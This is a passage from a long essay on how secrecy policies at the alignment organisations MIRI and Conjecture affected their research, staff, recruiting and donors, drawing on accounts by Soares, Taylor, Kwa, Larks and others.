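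Two similarly named pieces of work are easy to confuse with it. MIRI published a technical report by Soares, "Tiling agents in causal graphs", years before the policy. In 2018, Eisenstat solved a version of the tiling problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematical facts, and MIRI published that result too. In its review of the year, MIRI told readers not to mistake Eisenstat's result for Soares's forthcoming paper.

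MIRI did not say in its 2020 or 2024 update whether it had considered releasing the programme's results. One plausible reason for continued secrecy is that Soares still had hope in the theory, and by his 2018 reasoning, a theory that might yet work could also help capabilities researchers. Another is that writing up failed research takes time, and some of the people who had done it were leaving.

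However, the safety reason for nondisclosure had weakened if MIRI's own expectations were right. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Soares had accepted in 2018 that publishing a new theory was less dangerous if AGI was close. It would also be less useful, because alignment researchers would have little time to build on it. But they could immediately use an account of what had gone wrong to avoid the same mistakes.

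After the programme ended, someone explaining MIRI's position on a discussion forum summed it up as "Discouraged". This person thought the best way to find a direction that would excite Yudkowsky or Soares was for hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, after which much of the field could switch to the most successful. This plan works best if people also report their failures, since others may otherwise unknowingly repeat them. MIRI had spent about three years on an approach that few others were trying, and told other researchers only that it hadn't worked.

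### Conjecture's first eight months

Conjecture's founders were disappointed with their results sooner than MIRI was. In their November 2022 retrospective, they and a colleague, Chris Scammell, wrote that most of Conjecture's efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Because they thought AGI was near, they set a demanding standard. They wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works", and they did not count hard work, popularity or originality as progress.

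They went through the company's projects in turn:

- Its engineers had built software for running and studying large language models that they thought comparable to that of many industry laboratories. The founders called this useful only as a means to other research.
- Its interpretability team had studied polytopes. A network of the usual kind divides its possible inputs into a vast number of regions, called polytopes, and does a single simple calculation within each. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, and the team found that polytopes did this less. But nobody could yet do anything new with the finding, and the founders called its practical use "negligible".
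- The theory that GPT-like models simulate many characters had been popular, but experienced alignment researchers told Conjecture that it did not help them. It had taken months and led to one main piece of writing.
- The work on the history and philosophy of alignment research had mostly described the hard problem without solving any of it.
- Refine, the incubator, had given its five participants a better understanding of alignment, but had not produced the radically new research agendas it was for. Conjecture decided not to run it again.

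Every research project on this list was public. The founders did not say how many secret projects the company had or how any of them had gone. "Most of our efforts" could include the secret projects, which would mean those had mostly disappointed too, or it could refer only to the public ones.

The founders blamed some of the slow progress on spending too long polishing their work to impress funders and avoid embarrassing themselves, which they called "a bad policy". Conjecture decided to publish faster and with less polish, except for anything infohazardous. It also moved from long projects to short research cycles, and reported that its interpretability team had learned more in the past two months than in the first six.

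Commenters disagreed about whether speed would help. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly agreed with publishing rough work. He thought the field was full of experiments that one person could finish and write up in about a day. He also said that people outside universities could share partial results more easily, because academics lose credit if someone else publishes first. Alex Flint pointed out that progress in alignment had usually been slow and seemed to come from thinking about the problem for long periods, and asked how Conjecture chose what to work on in a two-week sprint. Soares's team at MIRI had spent a great deal of time thinking about the problem, and that had not been enough either.

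Ben Pace, who had commented on MIRI's policy in 2018, said he had earlier advised Conjecture to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them, and was glad it had. He had worried that the work would be much worse, and rated what he had seen around the 88th percentile of what he had expected.

Conjecture published faster for a while after the retrospective. Its list of articles has 15 entries from its launch in April 2022 through the retrospective, or about two a month. It published 17 in the next three months. One of the first, on 13 December, was an interim report on sparse autoencoders, which are a way to separate the overlapping features, or ideas, that a neural network stores. The researchers made artificial data from features they had chosen, then trained a small network to reconstruct the data while using as few of its internal units as possible. The small network recovered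 the original features. Because the researchers knew the right answer, they could check that the method worked before anyone relied on it for a real language model.

This unfinished report may have been Conjecture's most influential piece of research. A former Conjecture researcher wrote in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) of having "helped start the SAE (sparse autoencoder) boom" there, though people tend to be generous about their own part in a success. Still, the founders had given their gloomy assessment of Conjecture's research only three weeks before the report appeared, which shows that eight months was early to judge it.

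### Cognitive emulation, and the end of the company

Conjecture's publishing slowed after February 2023, and it listed only eight more articles in the following year. Half of them concerned policy, forecasts or the company itself, and only two described experiments on neural networks. By then the company had adopted a new plan called cognitive emulation. It wanted to build systems whose limits people could predict, rather than align an AGI directly. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, lead author of the report on sparse autoencoders.

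In Conjecture's February 2024 retrospective, *Conjecture: 2 Years*, Leahy wrote that most of what the company had tried had not worked, and that it had gone through "many months of dead ends" before settling on cognitive emulation. By then the company had 20 people, was "all in" on the idea and had its first business customers.

Leahy said the company broke thinking tasks into simple steps and combined language models with ordinary software to perform each step with "perfect accuracy". It could then join the steps into longer tasks. He said such a system might write worse poetry than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but if told to do ten simple things in order, it would do them every time.

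This plan depends heavily on reliability at each step. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps about 37% of the time. Leahy gave no figures for how often Conjecture's systems succeeded or on what tasks, so readers could not tell whether Conjecture had built such a system.

In 2023 Conjecture's two anonymous critics called cognitive emulation extremely ambitious and doubted that it could succeed. They also said they could not evaluate it properly because Conjecture was withholding details under its infohazard policy. Several commenters had asked for a concrete research path and received no answer.

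In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software". In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, which campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. Like MIRI's leaders, he had moved from trying to solve alignment to trying to persuade governments to restrict AI.

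### What could outsiders tell from these verdicts?

Outsiders have good reason to believe both organizations when they admit failure, because neither had much to gain from exaggerating it. MIRI told its donors that it had spent three years on a project it no longer believed in, and Conjecture criticized itself while it was still hiring. There is more reason to doubt the favourable reports. MIRI's appeared in an annual review and a fundraising post, and Leahy expressed confidence in cognitive emulation in a post inviting more businesses to become partners. Soares seems to have sincerely expected exciting results, but only for about a year.

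Soares's admission of failure applied only to the 2017 programme. Most of the work in MIRI's other programmes was also nondisclosed by default, and MIRI published no verdict on it. That work might include a valuable theorem or nothing of interest. Soares was also judging whether the 2017 programme should remain MIRI's main effort, not whether any part of it could help somebody else. Software that was useless for building a safe AGI might still have interested people who design programming languages, but only somebody who had seen it could judge that.

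The 2023 critics, who had no stake in Conjecture's public work, agreed with its founders that the research had achieved little, but for different reasons. The founders thought they had polished their work too much, whereas the critics found many of the posts hard to understand and thought the evidence in them was often selective. The critics wanted Conjecture to raise its standard for publishing, just when it had decided to lower it. They doubted that all its research combined would make an acceptable paper for an academic workshop, which has a lower standard than a main conference.

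Another researcher, who considered Leahy a colleague and rejected the criticisms of his character, also thought that only a few of Conjecture's posts had been as good and original as expected. The researcher suggested that the cause might be the company's restrictive information policies, the usual troubles of a startup or the difficulty of the research. Soares had not included secrecy among his three causes, and this researcher had no way to tell which explanation was right.

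## What did secrecy do to the people working under it?

Jessica Taylor and Thomas Kwa, two former MIRI researchers, have written at length about working with secrets there. Taylor left in 2017, the year before MIRI announced its policy, and Kwa arrived almost four years after the announcement, so they worked under different rules. Soares, who ran MIRI in both periods, disputed parts of both accounts.

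### Taylor's account of 2017

Taylor joined MIRI in 2015 after turning down a machine-learning job at Google. She enjoyed the work at first, helped develop logical induction, and still counts some of her research there among her best. According to her 2021 essay *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality), things changed in 2017, when MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about.

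She wrote that MIRI told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since anyone on a secret project might then have to admit they were on one. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who would introduce people with similar projects. In a follow-up essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she identified the executive as Soares.

Taylor was describing the first year of MIRI's 2017 research programme, when MIRI already kept its exploratory work private but had not yet announced its policy, which it did on 22 November 2018. Her account is still relevant to the policy because Soares argued in 2018 that secrecy let researchers discuss an idea with colleagues before anyone judged whether it was dangerous. Researchers have much less of that freedom if they may not ask colleagues what they are working on. MIRI may have relaxed that rule before the announcement,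 or the freedom may have existed only within each project.

Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that open discussion of it in her circle would make AGI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were. MIRI had meant its secrecy partly to spare researchers from worrying about the harm that publishing might do, but Taylor felt constantly encouraged to think about that harm, and never about the benefits of publishing or the harm of staying silent.

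### Is it normal to keep secrets from colleagues?

One reader of Taylor's essay said that trying to keep secrets inside MIRI "seems nuts". The reader argued that if people at MIRI understood how hard alignment was, MIRI should have wanted them to be as productive as possible, and so to talk to each other without asking permission.

Another reader replied that people on classified government projects routinely work under such rules. They cannot discuss a project even with someone in their own small group unless that person needs to know about it, and they cannot admit that some projects exist. This reader did not know how MIRI applied its rules, or whether its secrets deserved protection. A third explained that such rules are meant to limit how much one mistake can reveal, since even trustworthy people occasionally slip. The reader who had found the secrecy absurd accepted the explanation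 and admitted to not having thought much about organizational design.

Another argument was that by the time researchers know they have a dangerous secret, it may be too late to set up rules for keeping it, so an organization might sensibly adopt the rules early and fix their faults while little is at stake. Kwa later proposed that his own team do the reverse, working in public until it started to produce impressive results and then going private, because he thought it was unlikely to make a breakthrough all at once.

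Taylor answered the comparison with governments by pointing out that MIRI's rule hid only who had recently started on a secret project, and she thought nobody could work out an idea about AI from that. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was, as Conjecture's policy did the following year.

This is a good argument against the rule, but Taylor also inferred from it that MIRI must have had some other motive, such as controlling its staff by isolating them, though she allowed that people might simply have copied this from each other. An organization new to secrecy can also choose a clumsy rule by accident. Another participant had the impression that many researchers liked saying nothing, because they didn't have to remember exactly what they were allowed to say. The reply was that the rule was compulsory.

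Governments are not a reassuring model for looking after staff, either. One reader supposed that military and intelligence organizations employ therapists with whom staff can discuss secret work, but others doubted it. One had heard second-hand that intelligence staff can lose their security clearance over a mental health problem, which gives them a strong reason to avoid treatment. Another, who had done classified work at an American company, had the impression that its security office would report personal problems to the military and did not intend to help. Many people evidently manage to work under government secrecy, but it may still harm them.

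### The dispute over Taylor's illness

Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017 and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She thought the main problem was that her work required her to think about the worst things a future AI might do, while she was usually unable to talk about them. She did not attribute the break to secrecy alone, and she had also taken psychedelic drugs.

Taylor said Soares told her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already out there and that somebody only had to put them together. He would not say how, because he thought that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself. She found this absurd, since designing an AGI was far beyond her abilities, and concluded that MIRI's leaders were claiming knowledge they did not have. Soares replied that he had not meant to call the idea likely and had not expected either of them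 to come up with a working design. Taylor still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

Whoever was right about that conversation, Taylor had identified a real problem. MIRI asked its staff to accept secrecy because some information was dangerous, but they could not check how dangerous it was without seeing it. They had to either trust their leaders' judgement or doubt it without evidence. Taylor added that when an organization withholds information from its researchers, they may wonder whether it thinks they have bad motives, and she had spent a lot of time worrying about her own motives.

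Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed Taylor's explanation. He blamed a circle of MIRI's critics that included Taylor, accusing it of encouraging distrust and drug use, though he acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. Taylor replied that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with the circle's central figure, and that at least two other former MIRI employees had suffered psychosis without having much contact with him. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts how much the secrecy contributed, and Taylor herself described many other influences.

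Soares wrote that he was sad she'd had a bad time and that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. But he recognized some of the conversations she described and felt that she had misunderstood him. For example, she had presented a plan involving advanced nanotechnology as something that "we" had to carry out. Soares said he had meant humanity, not MIRI, and had offered the plan as his best concrete idea so far, without much confidence that it would work. He remembered regular miscommunications like this before she left, and said another commenter's recollections were closer to his own. His reply did not specifically mention the rule against asking colleagues about their work.

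### Kwa's "info bubble"

Kwa arrived at MIRI in September 2022, after it had stopped treating the 2017 programme as its main work. He stayed for a year, full-time until March and quarter-time after that. Vivek Hebbar led his team, which also included Peter Barnett and later grew to six people. Soares mentored them loosely, talking to them for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

They set out to study what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", the possibility that an AI system's abilities will suddenly carry over to many new situations while its good behaviour does not. The project then turned into an attempt to understand goal-directed thinking in general.

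*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) is a written conversation in which Bird Concept and Raemon question Kwa about that year, with his teammates joining in later. Kwa was disappointed with the results and found the work frustrating. He mostly blamed the team's inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems to solve, and difficulty communicating with Soares. He also complained about the secrecy.

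The team had one "info bubble". As Kwa understood the rule, the team could share its own ideas as it saw fit but needed Soares's approval to share his outside the bubble. Bird Concept asked how anyone could tell the two apart. If Soares offered an unusual way of looking at a problem and a team member used it to reach a new insight, the insight came partly from each of them.

Kwa agreed that this was a problem. The project's whole purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, which the secrecy was meant to keep from spreading. Before telling an outsider anything, the team would have needed a long conversation about which of Soares's ideas it touched on and which earlier ideas those came from, and this discouraged them from sharing anything.

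An example from Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, shows how tangled this could get. Gillen wanted the simplest model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. One version represented the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of which facts bear on which others, so that the agent could make one part more detailed without changing the rest. Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to predict its own future planning, which led the team back to problems behind MIRI's older, published work on logical induction.

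Gillen discussed this openly, so it was evidently safe to share. But a strict reading of the rule would require someone to decide whether Soares's guidance made the result partly his. Although the team invented the model and found its fault, Soares had taught them to turn a vague confusion into a small concrete problem and had pointed out when they were going wrong.

### What the bubble kept out

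Soares also withheld from the team most of his detailed ideas about how thinking works, because he considered them close to ideas that could advance capabilities. According to Kwa, Soares accepted that sharing them would help somewhat, but he thought that good researchers could manage without them and that the team was too unlikely to succeed for the benefit to justify the risk.

The calculation makes sense on its own terms, since a small chance of success makes any help less valuable. But it is also somewhat self-fulfilling, because the ideas were withheld due to the low chance of success, and withholding them lowered it further. Kwa thought it more likely than not that full access would have made the project more successful. He pointed out that being stuck made mentorship more valuable to them, and he doubted that their ideas were dangerous.

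Bird Concept had heard a different complaint from past MIRI employees, who seem to have had to build one part of something without knowing what it was for. Bird Concept compared this to the Manhattan Project, where General Leslie Groves wanted each scientist to know only one part of the work. Kwa had heard similar things from former staff, but said his team had almost the reverse difficulty. Nobody had assigned them a part, so they had to find both a problem and a solution from scratch, without knowing what Soares knew. The complaints from former staff are second-hand and undated, but they fit Taylor's account of secrecy between colleagues.

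Secrecy also kept the team from hearing criticism. Shortly before the conversation, the team had talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at MIRI in 2019. He pointed out problems with the research and with the team's explanation of how it would help. If Kwa had heard about these problems earlier, he would have left sooner. Shlegeris's main point was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for them to make many easy discoveries.

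In 2019 Shlegeris worried that secrecy would deprive MIRI of its few highly informed critics. In Kwa's case, Shlegeris was one of those critics. Kwa listed the episode under excessive caution about secrets, which suggests the rules delayed the conversation, though he did not say anyone had forbidden it.

### Whose permission did the team need?

Soares disputed the rule itself in the discussion that followed. He said that he had made the information-sharing agreement with Hebbar, and that the team owed its privacy obligations to Hebbar and to Hebbar's "own best judgements", not to Soares. He had tried to explain this to the whole team several times, but accepted that the message might not have got through.

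If Soares was right, Kwa could have taken doubtful cases to his own team leader instead of waiting for a mentor who was available one week in six, and his team held back partly because its members misunderstood the agreement. Hebbar spoke only briefly in the conversation and did not mention the rule, so readers have only the two versions. Still, after a year, at least one member of a six-person team did not know whose approval he needed.

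Even after the project ended, Kwa wrote in the conversation that he was being vague and leaving things out because he wasn't sure how much Soares would mind. But he said he now worried less about sharing most things, since a year's work had not produced any impressive research.

Soares also corrected the impression that he was certain his ideas were dangerous. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he put his mind to it, but he wasn't confident that any particular idea would work, and he noted that most don't.

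Another participant defended the arrangement as voluntary, arguing that Soares and Yudkowsky are free to work closely only with people who agree to keep their secrets, and that anyone who finds this too burdensome can decline. The same participant had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people, and thought it reasonable to be wary of them.

Kwa had accepted the terms willingly. He joined to learn how Soares thinks, and said the team would certainly not have expected to do better without Soares. But a newcomer who agrees to keep secrets can know the rules without knowing whether the secrets are worth keeping. Another reader asked what had persuaded Kwa to accept that judgement, and wanted an answer based only on what Soares and Yudkowsky had written publicly.

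Gillen's experience of the same team was strongly positive. Gillen had learned more in six months than in any other part of life, thought the secrecy requirements "basically reasonable", and particularly valued Soares's help with research methods. Gillen still called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and thought communication problems had made it about half as fast as it could have been. But the project had already been running for months when Gillen joined, and Barnett remembered things improving markedly around June 2023, once the team understood what Soares wanted.

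Barnett's overall view fell between Kwa's and Gillen's. Barnett had learned a way of seeing the alignment problem that people can't really get from MIRI's published writing, and now felt much less like an idiot when thinking about it. But the team had lost months on work that Soares did not find promising. Barnett suspected that Soares had avoided stating the real aim partly to test whether the team would find good directions unaided. If so, he was withholding information for reasons unrelated to safety, but the effect on the team would have been much the same as if safety had been the reason.

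Soares, who had only skimmed the conversation, said it left out how the project began. Hebbar had asked him to mentor a few friends, Soares had been reluctant to give much time, and they had settled for occasional attention, which saddened them both.

### Did closed settings help people think?

MIRI's case for secrecy rested partly on reports that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone present could hear and discuss the same ideas. Taylor and Kwa do not contradict those reports, because both were partly outside the group that could speak freely. Taylor could not ask about her colleagues' projects, and Kwa's team did not hear most of what its mentor thought.

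Within their bubble, Kwa and his teammates could talk without restriction, and Gillen's description of proposing a model, breaking it and trying again sounds like the kind of discussion Soares hoped for. But a closed group relies heavily on its members to notice mistakes. Kwa said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and that this taught the team to express less disagreement. Kwa kept many of his objections to himself, fearing that Soares would despair and stop talking to him. The team would have had this problem even without secrecy, but regular conversations with people like Shlegeris might have made up for it.

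A promise of confidentiality also works differently depending on whose ideas it covers. At a retreat, it reassures speakers that their half-formed thoughts won't be repeated. When Kwa's team received ideas from Soares, the promise reassured him, but the team had to work out what it could still say. In 2018, Soares worried about researchers who avoid having ideas because they can't tell what the consequences might be. Kwa's team avoided sharing ideas for much the same reason.

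### How Conjecture planned for the strain

Conjecture expected its rules to be hard on people and discussed this in its policy document. Its staff were generally young and mostly immigrants, and most socialized mainly with coworkers. They spent much of that time talking about their projects, so an employee on a secret project lost part of their social life.

Conjecture partly welcomed the difficulty. It wrote that the emotional toll was "well aligned with reality", warned that attempts to reduce it could make things worse, and preferred not to employ people who struggled to keep secrets. But it accepted that it would not always recognize such people in advance. It also reasoned that someone who feels stressed or isolated is more likely to let a secret slip, so that looking after staff was part of keeping secrets. It listed six things that made this more likely:

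- a person's main projects are secret
- a secret project goes on for a long time
- a project is particularly frightening
- a project is frightening in a way that isn't obvious
- the person's trusted friends are outside the project
- the person's character or circumstances make secrecy harder

Several of these fit the accounts from MIRI, although Conjecture did not mention Taylor. Taylor's work was frightening, and colleagues she might have confided in were on projects she could not ask about. MIRI referred her to Anna Salamon for advice on the psychology of keeping secrets, which she described as amounting to a lesson in how to "shut up better". She did not go because she did not trust Salamon to put her welfare first.

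Conjecture considered three remedies. It could avoid giving anyone only secret projects, put people who were used to being open with each other on the same project, or give each project a trusted person for emotional support who knew roughly what the project was about but not how anything worked. It promised none of these and labelled them considerations for staff, not policy. Two employees, Rachel and Chris, volunteered to hear concerns from anyone who preferred not to approach the founders.

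The support person could make a leak less likely, even though Conjecture argues that every extra person makes one more likely. By Conjecture's formula, five people who are each 95% reliable have a 77% chance of all keeping a secret, and a sixth person lowers this to 74%. But if having someone to talk to raised each person's reliability to 96%, the chance that all six keep the secret would be 78%. Because the gain needed is small, the idea is reasonable even for a company that cares only about leaks. A confidant from outside the project could offer less, because an employee could tell them about feeling isolated but not what the work was.

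Conjecture also didn't want secrecy to harm anyone socially. Access to a secret was not supposed to be a sign of status, and a junior engineer might know things that a senior one did not. Taylor had described something very different at MIRI, where she felt that joining an inner ring required pretending to know how to build AGI. A written rule also spares employees from having to justify each refusal to talk. These intentions are sensible, but Conjecture wrote them down when the policy was new, so they are not evidence of how its staff came to feel under it.

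### Who speaks, and who stays quiet?

When Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong in the same building, warned in a comment against accepting secrets lightly. He was repeating advice he had recently given a friend who was looking for a job in alignment. Pace meant that public discussion stopped being worth the effort for almost everyone who worked at MIRI or handled confidential government information, but he did not mean that nobody should do either.

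Kwa's hesitation over what he could say is a fair example. Others coped better: Kosoy reported no direct effect from MIRI's policy, and Shlegeris answered a long series of public questions in the same month Pace gave his warning. People who set their own limits on what to share, or who mostly talked about other subjects, seem to have found secrecy easier than those who had to work out which ideas were someone else's.

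In August 2024, Abram Demski, who had co-written *Embedded Agency*, published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. Demski wrote that MIRI had left "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work, but still thought that some worthwhile work should be non-public or even highly secret. This was a single remark in a post about future research plans, and Demski did not explain what had been tiring.

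Such accounts cannot show how common the strain was. People who were content had little reason to write about secrecy, and of the six on Kwa's team, only Kwa and Gillen gave an opinion on the rules. Taylor admitted that her disillusionment might have made her exaggerate how far MIRI had declined since 2017.

Unhappy people also had reasons to keep quiet. Taylor waited four years, partly out of fear, and wrote only after a former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organization, had described similar troubles there. Her essay's score on LessWrong was above 200 before Alexander commented on it. By December it had fallen to 61, while his comment had reached 382. Soares hesitated to reply to her because he didn't want people to think that if they criticized a former employer, the employer would show up to argue.

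The accounts are useful evidence of how secrecy can go wrong, especially where people who disagree about other things agree on what happened. Soares and Kwa disagreed about the terms of the agreement, but both said the team did not fully understand it. Kwa and Gillen disagreed about whether the rules were reasonable, but both thought poor communication with Soares had held the project back.

People outside MIRI had trouble putting the separate complaints together. Raemon said that Kwa's description matched other things people had said about Soares and MIRI, and thought it moderately likely that some change was needed. But those people had all made similar requests for confidentiality, so Raemon did not know enough to say what should change.

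## What did secrecy cost with donors, recruits and other researchers?

Soares had predicted that nondisclosure would make it harder for MIRI to hire, raise money, get feedback and help other researchers, and that keeping secrets would bring social and administrative burdens. Taylor and Kwa described the social burdens as insiders. Outsiders can at least roughly check the other predictions against MIRI's hiring, its income and what donors and researchers wrote about it.

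### Hiring without papers

At the end of 2017 MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff in two years. By May 2019 it had added three and thought it would most likely reach six to eight by the end of the year. In a December fundraising post, MIRI (2019) announced eight new research staff, with a ninth due to start in February 2020.

MIRI thus came within one or two people of its target, which suggests that secrecy did not badly damage recruiting. But MIRI also spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, when it had planned to spend about $2.8 million, and recruiting was the largest item in the difference. Nobody knows how many people the same money would have brought in if candidates could have read the research first.

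A group that publishes its work can get to know candidates, and they it, when they send questions about its papers or extend the results. MIRI could still recruit this way for agent foundations but not for the 2017 programme, so it met programmers for that in person. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018 and eight more in 2019, paid everyone's expenses, and planned ten for 2020. Participants discussed AI risk, practised reasoning techniques and heard about the work of MIRI and other safety teams. MIRI typically drew its hires and job trials from these workshops. Of the 2018 participants, one had joined full-time by May 2019, four had taken internships and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year.

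Internships gave MIRI and potential recruits more time to decide whether to work together. MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018, for about two and a half months each. It spent about $170,000 more on them than it had budgeted, partly to offer engineers more competitive pay. It wanted to hire three of the nine and had made offers to two.

Workshops are probably a better way to judge a programmer than reading their papers, but they tell the programmer less about MIRI than published research would. Candidates could find out whether they liked the people and how they thought, but presumably had to take the main research programme largely on trust until they joined. Workshops also miss people who would have discovered MIRI by reading its research, as Hobson worried in 2018. The hiring figures don't show how many such people there were.

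A public reputation still helped. Hubinger, one of the hires MIRI announced in December 2019, had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* and kept publishing after he joined. Kmett was well known among Haskell programmers before MIRI hired him, and his connections kept bringing in candidates.

MIRI expected to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Instead, it dropped the 2017 programme as its main work, and most of its engineers had reportedly left by late 2021. The engineers had joined a project they could not properly examine beforehand, and within a few years MIRI had moved away from the work that suited them.

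### Did donors give less?

MIRI raised 12% less in 2018 than in 2017, and the number of contributors fell by 16%, mostly because it attracted 27% fewer new donors. The nondisclosure policy probably wasn't the main cause, because MIRI didn't announce it until 22 November 2018.

Cryptocurrency prices distort the comparison further. They were high in December 2017, and many of MIRI's supporters owned cryptocurrency. Gifts of cryptocurrency fell from 42% of donations in 2017 to 23% in 2018, a drop of $1.2 million. Total income fell by only about $0.7 million, so other giving rose by roughly half a million dollars.

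| Year | Raised | Spent | Large gifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | About $5.8 million | $2.1 million | Cryptocurrency worth about $2.4 million in total |
| 2018 | Just over $5.1 million | Just over $3.75 million | $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy; $1.02 million from an anonymous Ethereum investor; $529,000 recommended by the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2019 | No total in MIRI's December post | About $6 million | None listed in that post |
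| 2020 | $6.4 million to $6.9 million by 21 December | Slightly above $7.4 million | $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy; at least $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

The 2020 total is a range because MIRI did not make clear whether the $903,000 included a $563,000 award it also announced. The award came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and others.

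The year-end fundraiser is the only part of MIRI's 2018 income that clearly came after it announced its nondisclosure policy. It raised $951,000, compared with about $2.5 million a year earlier. The earlier fundraiser had coincided with the peak in cryptocurrency prices, so we can't tell from the drop what donors thought of the policy.

By 2020 MIRI relied much more on Open Philanthropy, which provided about 27% of its income in 2018 and roughly two-thirds in 2020. Contributors other than the two big funders gave about $1.1 million in 2020, when MIRI held no formal fundraiser. The 2018 total, excluding large gifts and the year-end fundraiser, was about $1.2 million. This comparison is crude, but it gives no sign that ordinary donors deserted MIRI.

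MIRI thanked its large funders in 2020 but did not say how they had judged its work, or whether any of them had seen the secret research. One participant in an online discussion recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought MIRI's work "pretty terrible" before the logical induction paper, and others there attributed a substantial later donation to that paper. If they were right, a published paper helped MIRI win money from the funder that mattered most in the secret years.

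### The donor who stopped giving

Larks, a LessWrong user and long-time donor, explained in detail why secrecy had changed their mind. Every December since 2016, Larks had reviewed AI safety organizations, comparing what each had produced that year with its budget. Other donors relied on these reviews. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019) referred readers interested in AI safety to Larks's comparison and explained how to find just the recommendations.

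Larks had given to MIRI for many years, considering its work groundbreaking and hard to replace. In December 2018, a month after the announcement, Larks stopped because of MIRI's lack of disclosure, adding that MIRI already had a large budget and reserves. Some of the money went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI instead.

Larks did not think the policy unreasonable, because donors who insist on seeing results may lead researchers to publish something dangerous to get funded, or to avoid risky subjects altogether. But donors who fund anyone claiming to have important secrets will attract charlatans. Larks added that an organization might also publish nothing because it has produced nothing worth publishing, enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets, or is doing something bad. Even able and sincere people could spend years "working on pointless stuff in splendid isolation".

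Larks considered three solutions. Donors could trust researchers of impeccable moral character, but Larks did not think the staff of MIRI, or of most other organizations, met that standard. Donors could hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Or major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks noted that if MIRI was doing this, it had not said so publicly. MIRI never announced such an arrangement, although it would have met the objection without requiring MIRI to publish its research.

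The reviews were somewhat unfair to MIRI because Larks mainly counted papers, which are easier to assess. Larks wrote that MIRI had published essentially nothing in 2018, with a few exceptions, but MIRI's own list for that year includes dozens of posts, among them *Embedded Agency*, which Larks praised.

Larks refused again in 2019. In 2020, Larks thought MIRI had good people and that the little it released was strong, but still could not endorse funding such a large organization for years without tangible evidence. Larks had given MIRI hardly any credit for its secret work, and so saw little reason to revise this judgement when the 2017 programme failed.

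MIRI could afford to lose this donor. By Larks's own count, its cash and pledged funding rose from about $9.4 million in late 2019 to about $13.4 million a year later, and large cryptocurrency gifts helped bring it to around $30 million in 2021.

### Was abuse the real danger?

Several people replied to Larks, including Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded. She agreed that donors could fairly judge an organization by its public output alone, but denied that secrecy should therefore disqualify it. She compared secret work to management overhead. Donors would prefer less overhead, she argued, other things being equal, but a charity with a lot of it may still do more good than one with little. This is right in principle, but MIRI's spending almost doubled between 2018 and 2020, so its public research had to be worth much more to justify the total.

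In a longer reply, a reader who still endorsed giving to MIRI was not worried that it would abuse its secrecy. The reader pointed out that MIRI had been cautious long before it adopted the policy, citing its slow release of logical induction. The reader also doubted that openness had ever provided much of a check, since most academics had ignored MIRI's published work and the few outsiders who engaged with it, such as Christiano, mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. The reader had never relied on such experts, and supported MIRI because its general account of AI risk made sense. Only after reading *Embedded Agency* did the reader understand the purpose of the technical research.

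This does more to answer the suspicion of bad faith than the suspicion of failure, because a sincere and cautious team can still pursue a hopeless idea. MIRI itself concluded that its main secret programme had largely failed, so the less sinister possibilities on Larks's list were closer to the truth.

The same reader also worried that secrecy was bad for recruitment and public discussion, and depended on MIRI's annual reports to know how the work was going. Without them, MIRI might one day reveal that it had been losing hope for years, catching out people who had planned around its success. Soares's admission of slow progress in 2019 reassured the reader, but Larks gave it little weight, thinking that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or pushy an organization is. The reader's view seems stronger, because an organization trying to attract money has little reason to exaggerate its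 disappointments. MIRI announced a year later that the work had failed.

### A request for accounts in 2025

In December 2025, when MIRI was seeking money from the public, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over the past several years. This person understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work for fear of spreading infohazards, and thought that might be acceptable to large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from everyone else. They suggested that even when a project was too dangerous to describe, MIRI could give its general type, the hours spent on it and whether it was still going.

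This request was modest. A count of working hours would not show anyone how to build an AI system, and MIRI had once published roughly similar figures, such as the cost of its internships.

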